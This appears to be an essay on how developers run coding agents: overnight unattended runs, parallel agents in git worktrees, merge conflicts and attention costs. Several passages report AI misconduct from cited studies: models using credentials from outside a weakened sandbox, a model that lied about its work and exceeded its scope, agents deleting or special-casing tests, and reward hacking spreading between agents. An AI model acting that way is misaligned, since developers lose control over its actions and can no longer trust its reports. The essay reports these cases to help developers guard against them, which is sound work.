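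Willison objects to relying on a model to approve actions because it may allow something it previously blocked. He would rather have a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also points out that auto mode lets agents install a project's listed packages, which wouldn't protect a developer if an attacker had tampered with a new version of one of them. Trębacz and colleagues concede that Auto-review gives up predictability for flexibility, and they don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic replies that each new capability has to be configured in a sandbox, and that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Developers can also run a sandbox and auto mode together in Claude Code.

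## The case for running agents unattended

Some developers prefer to do their checking before and after a run, rather than use manual approval or automated review to check individual actions. They limit what the agent can reach, define what "finished" means, let it run unattended, and judge the result by evidence such as passing tests. They argue that a bad command can do little damage if the agent works on a disposable copy of the code and can't reach anything valuable. They also argue that someone who watches an agent for six hours will mostly learn what they could have learned from an hour with the finished work.

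Permission prompts also don't work when nobody is there to answer them. If the agent asks at 11 p.m. whether it may install a package, it waits until morning. A developer who wants the agent to work overnight has to decide in advance how such requests will be handled. This doesn't require bypass mode, since an automated reviewer can answer them overnight.

### Preparing an overnight run

Suppose a project's tests take 40 minutes and a developer wants an agent to speed them up overnight. Osmani recommends writing a contract before every run, with eight parts. For this job, it might look like this:

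| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | All the tests finish in under 15 minutes |
| Scope | Test code and test configuration |
| Non-goals | Deleting, skipping or weakening tests; changing the product itself |
| Tools and permissions | Its own branch, a throwaway database, and an access key for this repository only; no production passwords and no messages to other people |
| Stopping condition | Three complete runs in a row under 15 minutes, with every test passing |
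| Evidence | Timings before and after, the number of tests run, and the logs |
| Escalation | Nobody is available, so the agent writes its question down and stops |
| Budget | Six hours, a fixed amount of model usage, and three failed approaches |

The non-goals matter here because the quickest way to speed up the tests is to delete the slow ones. An agent that deleted them would meet both the goal and the stopping condition. Counting the tests before and after would reveal the deletion.

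Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, similarly argues that each run needs a clear end point. "Improve the billing service" lacks one, unlike a request to prevent duplicate charges at one point in the payment system, show the test, and stop before changing the database's structure. Hall also uses budgets to catch runs that have stopped making progress. Twenty minutes on a slow test may be fine, but not twenty minutes alternating between two incompatible designs. In an unattended run, the program around the agent has to enforce these limits because the agent may not detect that it is stuck.

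A separate branch makes the agent's changes easy to discard. But Hall points out that separate working folders don't isolate a shared database, so the example includes a throwaway database.

A sandbox enforces part of the contract whatever the agent does. Osmani suggests limiting which folders an agent can write to and which commands it can run. For an overnight run, a container or virtual machine is safer than the developer's laptop. Network access is a harder decision, because the agent may need it to download packages, but the same connection can leak private code. A short list of permitted addresses is a reasonable compromise. A sandbox can't control what happens on a remote server once the agent has logged in with a valid password, so the passwords also need limits.

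*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes overnight runs at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Nuro's research agents try to improve its driving software's evaluation scores. An agent studies cases the software missed, drafts a proposal, runs experiments and uses the results to try again. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started one at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Zhou uses auto mode for this work, and Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

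An agent in a container with its approval prompts turned off could also work all night, though Zhou says that only auto mode makes such runs possible. The account comes from Anthropic's own site, and Vorwerck doesn't mention whether Nuro merged the three pull requests. It is better evidence that such runs happen than that they usually produce useful work.

Nuro's task suits an unattended run because the agent can use each experiment's score to tell whether its last change helped. Work that mixes research, design, coding and deployment is a poor fit because, in Hall's experience, the agent starts treating its own earlier guesses as facts. Hall splits such work wherever somebody has to make a decision. A developer could then choose the design during the day and leave the agent to implement it at night.

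### What a good handover contains

After an overnight run, the developer has to work out what happened without having watched it. Hall judges a run by whether somebody can review it without reading the whole transcript. The handover should record what the agent finished, what failed, what remains and what to do next, so that a fresh session can continue from there.

In a useful handover on the slow tests, the agent might report that it cut the time from 40 minutes to 18 and that all 2,310 tests still run. It might add that running the database tests in parallel caused random failures, so it abandoned that approach, and that getting below 15 minutes would mean replacing a library. The agent missed its goal, but the developer now has faster tests and can decide whether to replace the library.

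Osmani warns against "summary substitution", where the agent's account of its work replaces the review. The developer should get the same evidence as after a supervised run, including the changed lines, test results, logs and known gaps. Hall also has a second agent read the committed changes and report problems by file and line. The second agent doesn't fix anything, so its report stays separate from the work it reviews.

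Passing tests are weaker evidence if the agent could edit the tests. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task properly. For most jobs, a developer can keep a copy of the tests where the agent can't change it. The agent in the example has to edit the tests, so the developer could instead add a few bugs on purpose and check that the faster tests still catch them.

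Even genuine test results omit a lot about the quality of an agent's work. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically, so developers still have to read the code or accept the risk of not reading it.

### Where unattended work falls on Osmani's scale

Osmani sorts work with agents into six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What the person does |
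|---|---|---|
| 0. Assist | Makes suggestions | Decides whether to use each one |
| 1. Supervised action | Edits files and runs commands | Approves anything consequential |
| 2. Scoped task delegation | Completes a bounded task | Stays nearby and can interrupt |
| 3. Goal-driven autonomy | Plans, acts, tests and reviews until it meets a measurable condition | Sets the condition and judges the evidence |
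| 4. Parallel delegation | Works alongside other agents, each on its own part | Divides the work and reviews the parts |
| 5. Managed-by-exception orchestration | A manager agent hands out work and checks it | Sets the policies and handles exceptions |

The overnight run in the example belongs at level 3, which includes Codex's Goal mode and Claude Code's `/goal` command, although none of the levels is called "unattended". Level 1 can't work overnight because the agent would stop at the first consequential action. Level 2 is borderline, since Osmani expects the developer to stay nearby but also mentions that they may need to sleep. Levels 4 and 5 can also run unattended, but they add the problem of coordinating several agents.

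A higher level of autonomy isn't inherently better. Osmani would set the level by asking how quickly the developer would discover a mistake, how cleanly they could undo it, and what would prove the work correct. The answers don't always depend on how important the work sounds. A payment system change that is well tested and easy to undo may warrant more autonomy than automated documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

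### Longer tasks and better odds

The case for running agents unattended is more plausible than it was a year ago because models can complete much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour.

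A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long a skilled person takes. In METR's standard method, professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to predict how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's horizon, the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted rate is 50%, and it is higher for shorter tasks. If *b* were 1, for example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete four out of five tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

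The figure therefore doesn't mean that a developer can safely leave an agent alone for 27 hours. METR says that a time horizon isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours may take an agent only a few. The score is also a poor measure of safety, because a run that fails harmlessly counts the same as one that would have wiped a database.

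The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the growth rate barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, the figure could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most programming. They are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically checkable, which is roughly what developers try to achieve with a good contract. The results probably apply better to a carefully prepared overnight run than to everyday work on an old codebase.

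The tasks agents can complete are much shorter when measured on companies' own work than when estimated from benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking on model training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

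Unattended runs can be worthwhile even if half of them fail. A run saves time on average when the chance of success multiplied by the hours a success saves is greater than the hours spent on preparation and review. If half of the runs succeed, each success saves eight hours, and preparation and review together take two hours per run, the average gain is two hours per run. This assumes that the developer recognizes a failure during the review and that the agent hasn't damaged anything before then.

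Rerunning a failed task the next night may not help. METR tested GPT-5, an older model, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a failed run helps only with the mixed group, so changing the task or the instructions first usually makes more sense.

### When agents exceed their limits

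A contract is only useful if the agent keeps to it or something else enforces it. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether they would use passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

That is a large improvement, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave in ordinary overnight runs, where the sandbox should be stronger and the temptations fewer. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer who relied on the model's restraint would have had little protection with Mythos 5, and can't be sure that the next model will be as restrained as Mythos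 5.2.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to use in Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected the model to be especially good at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and at reporting what it had done. These two faults are worse together when an agent runs unattended, because the developer may learn about an unauthorized action only from the agent's report. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but the case shows that a more capable model can be less suitable for unattended work.

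Supporters of unattended runs rightly reply that an agent can't use credentials it doesn't have. If the overnight machine has no credentials for the production database, the database will reject the agent's commands whether the agent is careless, hijacked or deliberately disobedient. Hall recommends separate permissions for production and development for this reason. Gusto, the payroll company, routes its agents' connections to outside services through a controlled gateway, so their permissions are narrow before auto mode checks anything.

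For this to work, the developer has to remove the passwords from everywhere the agent can reach, because an agent can search for passwords that its instructions leave out. The agent also needs some access to do its job, and it can misuse that access. The overnight agent in the example can read private source code, so a hijacked run could try to send that code out through any open network connection. The agent could also write faulty code that passes the tests, and withholding passwords won't prevent a developer from merging that code the next morning.

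## The case for running several agents at once

An agent that runs without asking for approval leaves the developer with little to do until it finishes. Supporters of parallel agents use that time to start a second agent on a different task. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends running three to five sessions at once, each with its own copy of the project's files, and calls this the "biggest productivity unlock". The developer has to brief the second agent, review its work and switch between the two, but the agents do most of their work at the same time.

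### Separate tasks and split tasks

The case for running several agents at once is strongest when no task needs another's result. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), four agents searched for better algorithms in separate working folders and took about a quarter to a third of the time one agent would have needed. The longest search took roughly 20 hours, compared with an estimated 70 for one agent, based on the sum of the four agents' working times. This work suited parallel agents unusually well because each branch of the search could proceed without the others.

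Splitting one job between several agents brings less benefit. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared agents building whole programs alone with agents allowed to delegate parts to subagents. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. They didn't reliably save time, as the average run time fell from 27 minutes to 19 in one comparison but rose from 18 to 24 in another.

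Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but much of that gain seems to come from extra checking. With GPT-5.6 Sol, subagents added 8.8 points on average. Telling a single agent to study a working copy of the program first added 6.7 points and cost far less. The median gains were 4.9 points for subagents and 1.3 for the single agent, so a few tasks account for much of both averages. For one large job, a better prompt is probably worth trying before adding agents.

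### Giving each agent a worktree

Two agents in one folder can overwrite each other's edits, and each may end up testing the other's half-finished code. Git worktrees avoid this by giving each agent its own folder and branch. For a web shop, a developer might create one worktree for an agent that translates receipts and another for an agent that adds refunds:

```bash
git worktree add ../shop-receipts -b receipts
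git worktree add ../shop-refunds -b refunds
git worktree list
git worktree remove ../shop-refunds
```

The first two commands each create a folder beside the project and a new branch that starts from the current commit. The developer then opens a terminal in each folder and starts an agent there. The third command lists every worktree with its folder, commit and branch. The last command deletes the refunds folder but keeps the branch, and it fails if the folder contains uncommitted changes or new files that git doesn't track, unless the developer adds `--force`.

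Claude Code combines the first steps in one command, `claude --worktree refunds`. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, the new branch starts from the main version on the server by default, so it lacks any commits the developer hasn't pushed. If the developer chooses to remove the worktree when leaving the session, Claude Code also deletes the branch.

Git's manual explains that worktrees share everything except a few files that belong to each one. In practice, the division looks like this:

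| Each worktree has its own | All worktrees share |
|---|---|
| Project files | Commit history |
| Staging area (the changes chosen for the next commit) | Branches and the addresses of remote servers |
| Checked-out branch | Git configuration, by default |
| | Hooks (scripts that git runs at set moments, such as before a commit) |

A new worktree contains only files that git tracks, so the developer usually has to install the project's packages again and copy over local settings.

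Claude Code's saved approvals usually apply across worktrees too. If a developer clicks "don't ask again" for a command in the receipts session, the refunds agent and any agent started later in that repository can also run it without asking. Approving a command that seems harmless for one task can loosen the checks on another.

Worktrees also don't sandbox agents. When an agent works in a worktree, Claude Code blocks file edits and git commands that target the main project folder, but Anthropic notes that these checks don't catch an ordinary copy command that writes there.

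### Ports, databases and outside services

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that worktrees isolate code but not the running program. If both agents start the shop on port 3000, the second server may fail to start. The second agent's tests could then connect to the first agent's server and check the wrong code.

A shared database can cause more confusing failures. If one agent renames a column, the other agent's tests may fail, leading it to change code that was correct. A shared cache can give one agent results produced by the other's code. Outside services need the same care, since two agents using one test account with a payment company will see each other's orders.

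Copying the project's `.env` file, which often holds passwords and addresses, into every worktree is convenient, but it can cause agents to interfere with each other because each copy points to the same database and port. The developer has to change those values in each worktree. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) recommends separate databases, test data and ports, with credentials limited to each agent's task. Where that isn't practical, only one agent at a time should write to the shared resource.

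### A clean merge that breaks the program

In the shop's code, `send_receipt(order)` emails a receipt. The receipts agent changes the function to `send_receipt(order, language)`, with both arguments required, and updates the checkout page, the only place that calls it. Its tests pass. Meanwhile, the refunds agent writes a new file that calls `send_receipt(order)`. The call matches the old version of the function still in its worktree, so its tests pass too.

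The agents edited different files, so git merges both branches without a conflict. The main version now has a function that needs two arguments and a caller that supplies one, so the first refund fails. In a language such as Java, the compiler would reject the merged code, but Python reports the mistake only when that line runs, so a test has to make a refund to catch it.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) calls this a build conflict. It distinguishes build conflicts from textual conflicts, which git detects, and from semantic conflicts, where the merged code compiles but its parts rely on incompatible assumptions. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. One agent adds a cache for prices while another adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. After the merge, a price falls from 100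 to 80, but customers still see 100.

The developer can prevent the receipt error by choosing tasks that don't involve the same function. Refunds and a faster search page would have been a safer pair. Hall argues that interfaces, the points where parts of a program call each other, matter more than files when dividing up work. If both receipt changes are urgent, the developer can decide on the function's new form first and give it to both agents.

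Merge order also helps. The developer merges the receipts branch first, because other code depends on the function it changes. They bring the updated main version into the refunds worktree and run all the tests there. The refund test fails with a message about the missing argument, and the refunds agent adds the argument before its branch merges. The opposite order can work, but the receipts agent would have to fix a caller it had never seen.

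With more branches, the developer should run the tests after every merge. If they merge five branches and then test, a failure might come from any of ten pairs of branches. If they test after each merge, they know that the latest branch triggered the failure. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses a similar routine for textual conflicts, in which the agent that submitted the conflicting commit updates from the main version, fixes the conflict and resubmits. The same rule makes sense when the merge is clean but the tests fail.

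Xia and colleagues tested this kind of breakage with 12 functions from Django, a framework for building websites. A script renamed a function, added a required argument or changed what it returned, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The merged code broke in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the script's change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. The messages were complete and described finished work, so notes that agents write for each other while they work may help less.

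An agent that merges two branches also needs to know what each was for. In one example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents stored the same student records in incompatible ways. When a third agent merged their work, the result passed 30 of 31 tests if the agent had the full specification, but only two if it had just a list of the conflicts.

### How often agents' changes conflict

Xia and colleagues designed the changes in the Django experiment to clash, so its 97% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary work. They also tested 417 pairs of real Django tasks whose original pull requests had already merged, and combining the changes caused only one of 834 runs to fail. The everyday rate is probably higher, since development and review may already have made these tasks compatible. Nobody seems to have measured how often unreviewed changes from parallel agents merge cleanly but still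 break.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) replayed merges for 107,026 agent-written pull requests and found that 27.67% had textual conflicts with their target branch. It included only unmerged pull requests, which probably raises the rate. Conflicts were less common in small changes, affecting about 10% of pull requests that changed around two lines, compared with nearly 30% of those that changed around 25.

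In Xu and colleagues' collection of 33,596 pull requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. To measure conflicts, they tried merging one pair from each of 716 repositories. Of the pairs from the same product, such as Codex, 19.8% conflicted, compared with 41.7% of the pairs from different products.

That doesn't show that mixing products causes conflicts. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The gap shrank to 28.3% versus 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

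Pull requests that had changed no file in common accounted for 47.3% of the textual conflicts. Their branches had started from different versions of the project, and the differences between those versions caused the conflicts. Subramanian and colleagues could rebuild 48 of these 79 pairs on a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. So it helps to start parallel agents from the same recent commit, as well as to give them different files. Checking a pair of branches with `git merge-tree` took a median of 0.02 seconds, so a developer can test every pair before merging any of them.

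### From several sessions to one coordinating agent

With several sessions open, the developer has to remember which agent is changing what and carry information between the agents. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) describes this shift to several agents as moving from pairing with one AI to managing a team. The next step is to give much of that management to another agent.

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes several ways to do this in Claude Code. A developer can start independent sessions and follow them all on one screen, or let sessions message each other. In an agent team, a lead agent divides the project, assigns the parts and supervises the other agents. Agent teams are experimental and off by default. They don't give each agent its own worktree, so the lead has to assign different files to each agent. All of these options use more tokens than a single session.

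The two accounts below are individual reports by developers describing their own projects, with no comparison group.

Groth, who runs a company that makes Mac apps, describes how he works with agents in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026). He used to manage several agents himself, copying bug reports from a customer-support session into a coding session and trying to remember which agent was working on which code. From late August 2026, he gave each project a coordinating agent that writes no code. This agent starts a separate session for each piece of work, collects questions and brings him the decisions. Each of those sessions now has its own worktree, and a fresh agent reviews the result.

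Groth's app Backdrop received 363 commits from January to early September, then 2,028 commits and 478 merged pull requests in the next two weeks. The coordinator explains only part of this. In the first three weeks that he used one, in Codex, Backdrop received 65 to 92 commits a week. The weekly count reached 1,516 only after he moved the same setup to Claude Opus 5.5, and he credits the model for the difference. He also used to work for a day or more between commits, so the totals exaggerate the change. Another of his apps had 662 pull requests merged in five days, or one every 11 minutes around the clock, so he can't have read most of that code closely.

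In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) describes using one coordinating agent and six builder agents to make an application that answers questions about a user's documents. The application had about 81,000 lines of code and took 78 hours from first commit to handover. He spent about 20 to 24 of those hours on planning, decisions, feedback and testing. The agents' recorded activity totaled 138.5 hours, so on average fewer than two of the seven were active at once.

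Each builder owned one part of the repository and had its own copy of the files. The coordinator reviewed changes, waited for the required tests and merged them. Even so, agents made conflicting changes to shared files, and changes to the user interface could arrive before the server code they needed. Zehentleitner also found faults the tests had missed, including a chart built from documents he had deselected.

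An agent could read or change real users' data only if he approved it in that agent's own session. When the coordinator asked another agent to do something that needed this approval, the agent refused because he hadn't given it. This is a sensible rule for any coordinated setup, since an agent can relay consent incorrectly.

### When agents copy a teammate's cheating

Agents that read each other's work can also pick up bad solutions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer. The instructions forbade special code for particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent would therefore fail the faulty test or report it. To pass, an agent had to cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

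When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, an automatic check marked each agent's code as accepted or rejected, and teammates could read the record. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, which reduced cheating, but 34% of the agents that saw one of those cheats still cheated.

The result depends heavily on the model. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Anthropic's models are safer in general. Vaid tested only one of them, and cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

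The study gives only weak reason to worry about two agents working on unrelated tasks in separate worktrees, because Vaid's agents saw solutions to the problem they were working on, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The danger is greater when several agents attempt the same task, or when one broken test blocks every open branch. If one agent special-cases that test and its pull request passes the automatic checks, the others can read the code and do the same. A coordinator that merges whatever passes would make this easier.

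Starting a new session for each task should reduce the carry-over of cheating from one task to the next. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. A developer who finds a broken test should fix it before starting more agents on the same code.

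## The case for running only one or two agents

Developers who run only one or two agents generally accept that more agents write more code, but they object that every session sends its questions and finished work to the same person. Osmani (2026) writes in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that the agents run in parallel, but all the judgment has to pass through "exactly one serial processor", the developer.

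The programmer Adam Tornhill makes the same argument in *Scaling Agentic Coding As If People Still Mattered* (October 2026), which Martinelli (2026) quotes and discusses in *Five Agents, Fifty Decisions*. Tornhill says that running five agents is "more like 50" tasks than five, because each requirement leaves open many smaller design decisions, such as what a page shows when a list is empty or what happens when a blocked customer places an order. The 50 is an illustration, not a measurement. For each decision, the agent can either stop and ask, which interrupts the developer at an unpredictable moment, or guess, which leaves a decision in the code that nobody made on purpose.

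Tornhill runs several agents but allows only one "focus task" at a time, meaning work that needs his judgment and sign-off. The other agents do background work that he checks during breaks.

### Six agents and fifty threads

Snijder (2026), head of AI at the Dutch company Info Support, describes in *Week 37* a day when he had several small, independent jobs waiting, including a deployment bug and some documentation to tidy. He started one agent after another until he had six. Partway through, he looked at a screen full of terminals and had to ask himself what he had been doing. He estimates that the six agents produced a fraction of six agents' work and created an afternoon of cleanup.

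He then set himself three rules. Each agent gets its own worktree, no more than two coding agents run at once, and every session has a recognizable name and color. He expected to regret the lost speed but felt relieved, and says he finished more work the week after.

Some of Snijder's trouble came from agents sharing files and had little to do with attention. Several agents were editing the same folder, and one wrote files into his main copy of the project. Separate worktrees would have prevented much of that, even with six agents running. Since he introduced all three rules together, it's unclear from his account how much the limit of two contributed. His post, written with AI help from his daily journals, also gives no count of the work he finished before and after the rules.

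Jozefiak ran far more agents, and his problem was fatigue. In *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First* (2026), he describes three or four months of using agents for almost everything, with more than 50 active threads on some days. He got more done than ever and enjoyed it, but by the end of each week he felt as if he had spent it in meetings. He blames "a hundred teeny tiny decisions a day" and the context switching between them. His agents handled most of the work alone, and he mainly tested and approved the results, but doing fifty of these easy checks in a day wore him out. He says his ADHD made having so many threads attractive at first and then overwhelming.

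These accounts come from people who chose to write about their experiences, and developers who feel fine with six agents have less reason to publish a warning. Others notice the drawbacks but keep running many agents. In *The Flow Is Gone*, Danjou misses being able to hold a whole system in his head, but he keeps seven terminals open because he gets too much done that way to stop.

Jozefiak has since published *Agent Load Check*, a calculator that multiplies the number of threads by the checks each one needs and the minutes each check takes. In its example, 12 threads each need three four-minute checks a day, for a total of 36 checks and 2 hours 24 minutes. The result depends heavily on the four-minute figure, which is supposed to include the time it takes to get back into the work.

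### What a switch costs

*Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives an example of what getting back into the work involves. Someone asks an agent to make a worksheet generator keep its line breaks in the preview and the exported PDF, then goes to a meeting. An hour later, the agent reports that it has finished.

The person can easily find the right terminal, but then has to recall the whole goal, including the PDF. Next they have to open the changes to check the state of the code, and see that the agent fixed only the preview. Then they have to judge the agent's answer and decide what to tell it. Someone who remembers the request as "fix the line breaks" could look at the preview, see that it works and accept an incomplete fix.

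Programmers were slow to resume interrupted work long before they had agents. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analyzed about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. A new session began whenever a programmer returned after at least 15 minutes without activity in the editor. Programmers made their first change to the code in less than a minute in only 10% of sessions, and took more than half an hour in about 30%.

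A subset of 1,213 sessions also recorded where programmers looked. In 7.5% of them, the programmer made the first change without visiting another part of the code. On average, programmers looked at seven places first. Programmers who continued in the last piece of code they had edited made a change within a minute 35% of the time, compared with 16% for those who looked elsewhere first.

The half hour doesn't measure the time lost to an interruption. The recordings, mostly from 2005, don't show why people stopped, and a programmer might have spent a "break" looking for example code online. Programmers also spent some of the time before the first edit on debugging they would have had to do anyway. Work with agents is different too. A developer may only need to answer a question, which is quicker than editing code. But the code has changed in the meantime, so their memory of it may be wrong.

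Switching also affects the task a person switches to. Leroy (2009), in *Why is it so hard to do my work?*, used two experiments to study "attention residue", the thoughts about one task that persist after someone has moved to another. People did worse on the second task if they were still thinking about the first, and they found it hard to stop thinking about unfinished work. In one experiment, people did a word task and then assessed CVs. According to the British Psychological Society, those who had finished the word task under time pressure assessed the CVs better than both those who hadn't finished it and those who had finished it without time pressure.

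Leroy later interrupted people partway through a task. She told some that they would have five minutes to finish it when they returned, and others that they would have 15 (Chief Learning Officer, *Conquering Attention Residue*). The people who expected to be rushed were more distracted during the interruption. UW Bothell's *An ongoing study on the success of staying focused* (2024) reports that they overlooked errors and were less likely to choose the best option.

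A developer who reviews one agent's work while three others wait is in a similar position to the participants in Leroy's experiments, and overlooking errors is a serious fault in a reviewer. This comparison is my interpretation of the results, because nobody in the experiments was programming or supervising an agent.

Some switches between tasks disrupt work much less than others. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were slower to resume a task after a complex interruption than after a simple one, and slower after a long interruption than after a short one. In other experiments, people lost the least time and made the fewest errors when either the main task or the interrupting one was so simple that they didn't have to keep its details in mind. These findings fit Tornhill's rule better than a fixed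 limit of two agents. A developer can probably combine a difficult redesign with a routine package update, but two difficult redesigns may be too many.

### Why waiting is awkward

When developers mostly used AI for short requests, waiting hardly mattered. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output, based on screen recordings of 44 programming tasks. One said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, and another spent time on Twitter while he waited. By 2026, some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had agents that ran for 15 to 25 minutes, although these were among the longer runs.

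The developer usually can't tell in advance how long an agent will take. It might need two minutes or twenty. Watching it could waste twenty minutes. If the developer starts designing another feature instead, the agent may come back with a question just as the design problem has become clear to the developer, who must then drop the design or leave the agent idle. Checking messages fits into any gap, but after twenty minutes of it the developer has lost track of the agent's task.

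In *How I'm fighting the AI Brain Fry*, Kuhne (2026) describes how starting a second agent can lead to more threads than a developer can keep track of. He starts a second task because the first is slow. The first agent then replies with a point to clarify, a follow-up and a side task, each of which seems to need its own tab. Meanwhile, the second agent replies. Eventually he is switching between 20 threads and no longer knows where he began.

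Developers may underestimate how much switching between agents disrupts their work, because they choose when to switch. In a study summarized by It Will Never Work in Theory's *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2021), programmers thought that interruptions from other people disrupted them more than switching tasks by choice, but the voluntary switches were more disruptive.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes a study that Anthropic published in October about its own staff. Interactive Claude sessions were idle for about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". If agents already spend most of their time waiting for a person, adding another will mainly lengthen the queue. But an idle session costs very little, so its idle time isn't wasteful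 in the way an employee's would be. Fortin's company sells AI software, and the article promotes ways to give agents less attention.

Waiting for an agent is less of a problem for a developer who has something else to do. One developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) gives an agent a task before a meeting and reviews the result afterwards. Another used to do one thing at a time and now does two or three while waiting for AI.

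### The survey behind "AI brain fry"

Kuhne's title borrows the phrase "brain fry" from Bedard, Kropp and colleagues' article *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Harvard Business Review, March 2026). The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies. They defined brain fry as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and slower decisions.

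The main measure was a yes-or-no question. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of people who used AI at work said they had experienced this fatigue at some point. The share was 18% in software engineering and 26% in marketing, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Jozefiak cites figures showing that workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than others and were 19% more likely to report information overload.

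This is weak support for a limit of two agents. Somebody who had one bad afternoon counts the same as somebody exhausted every week, and respondents judged for themselves whether AI caused their tiredness. People in demanding jobs may also use more AI, which would produce the same pattern even if AI caused none of the tiredness. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* reports that productivity began to fall when people used three or more AI tools at once, but three different tools aren't the same as three sessions of one coding agent.

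*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 83% said that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents reduced mental effort. Half of all respondents reported a lower workload but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. So developers can have less work overall but more of the kind that tires them. The survey doesn't show whether these developers would have been less tired with fewer agents.

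### Better habits instead of fewer agents

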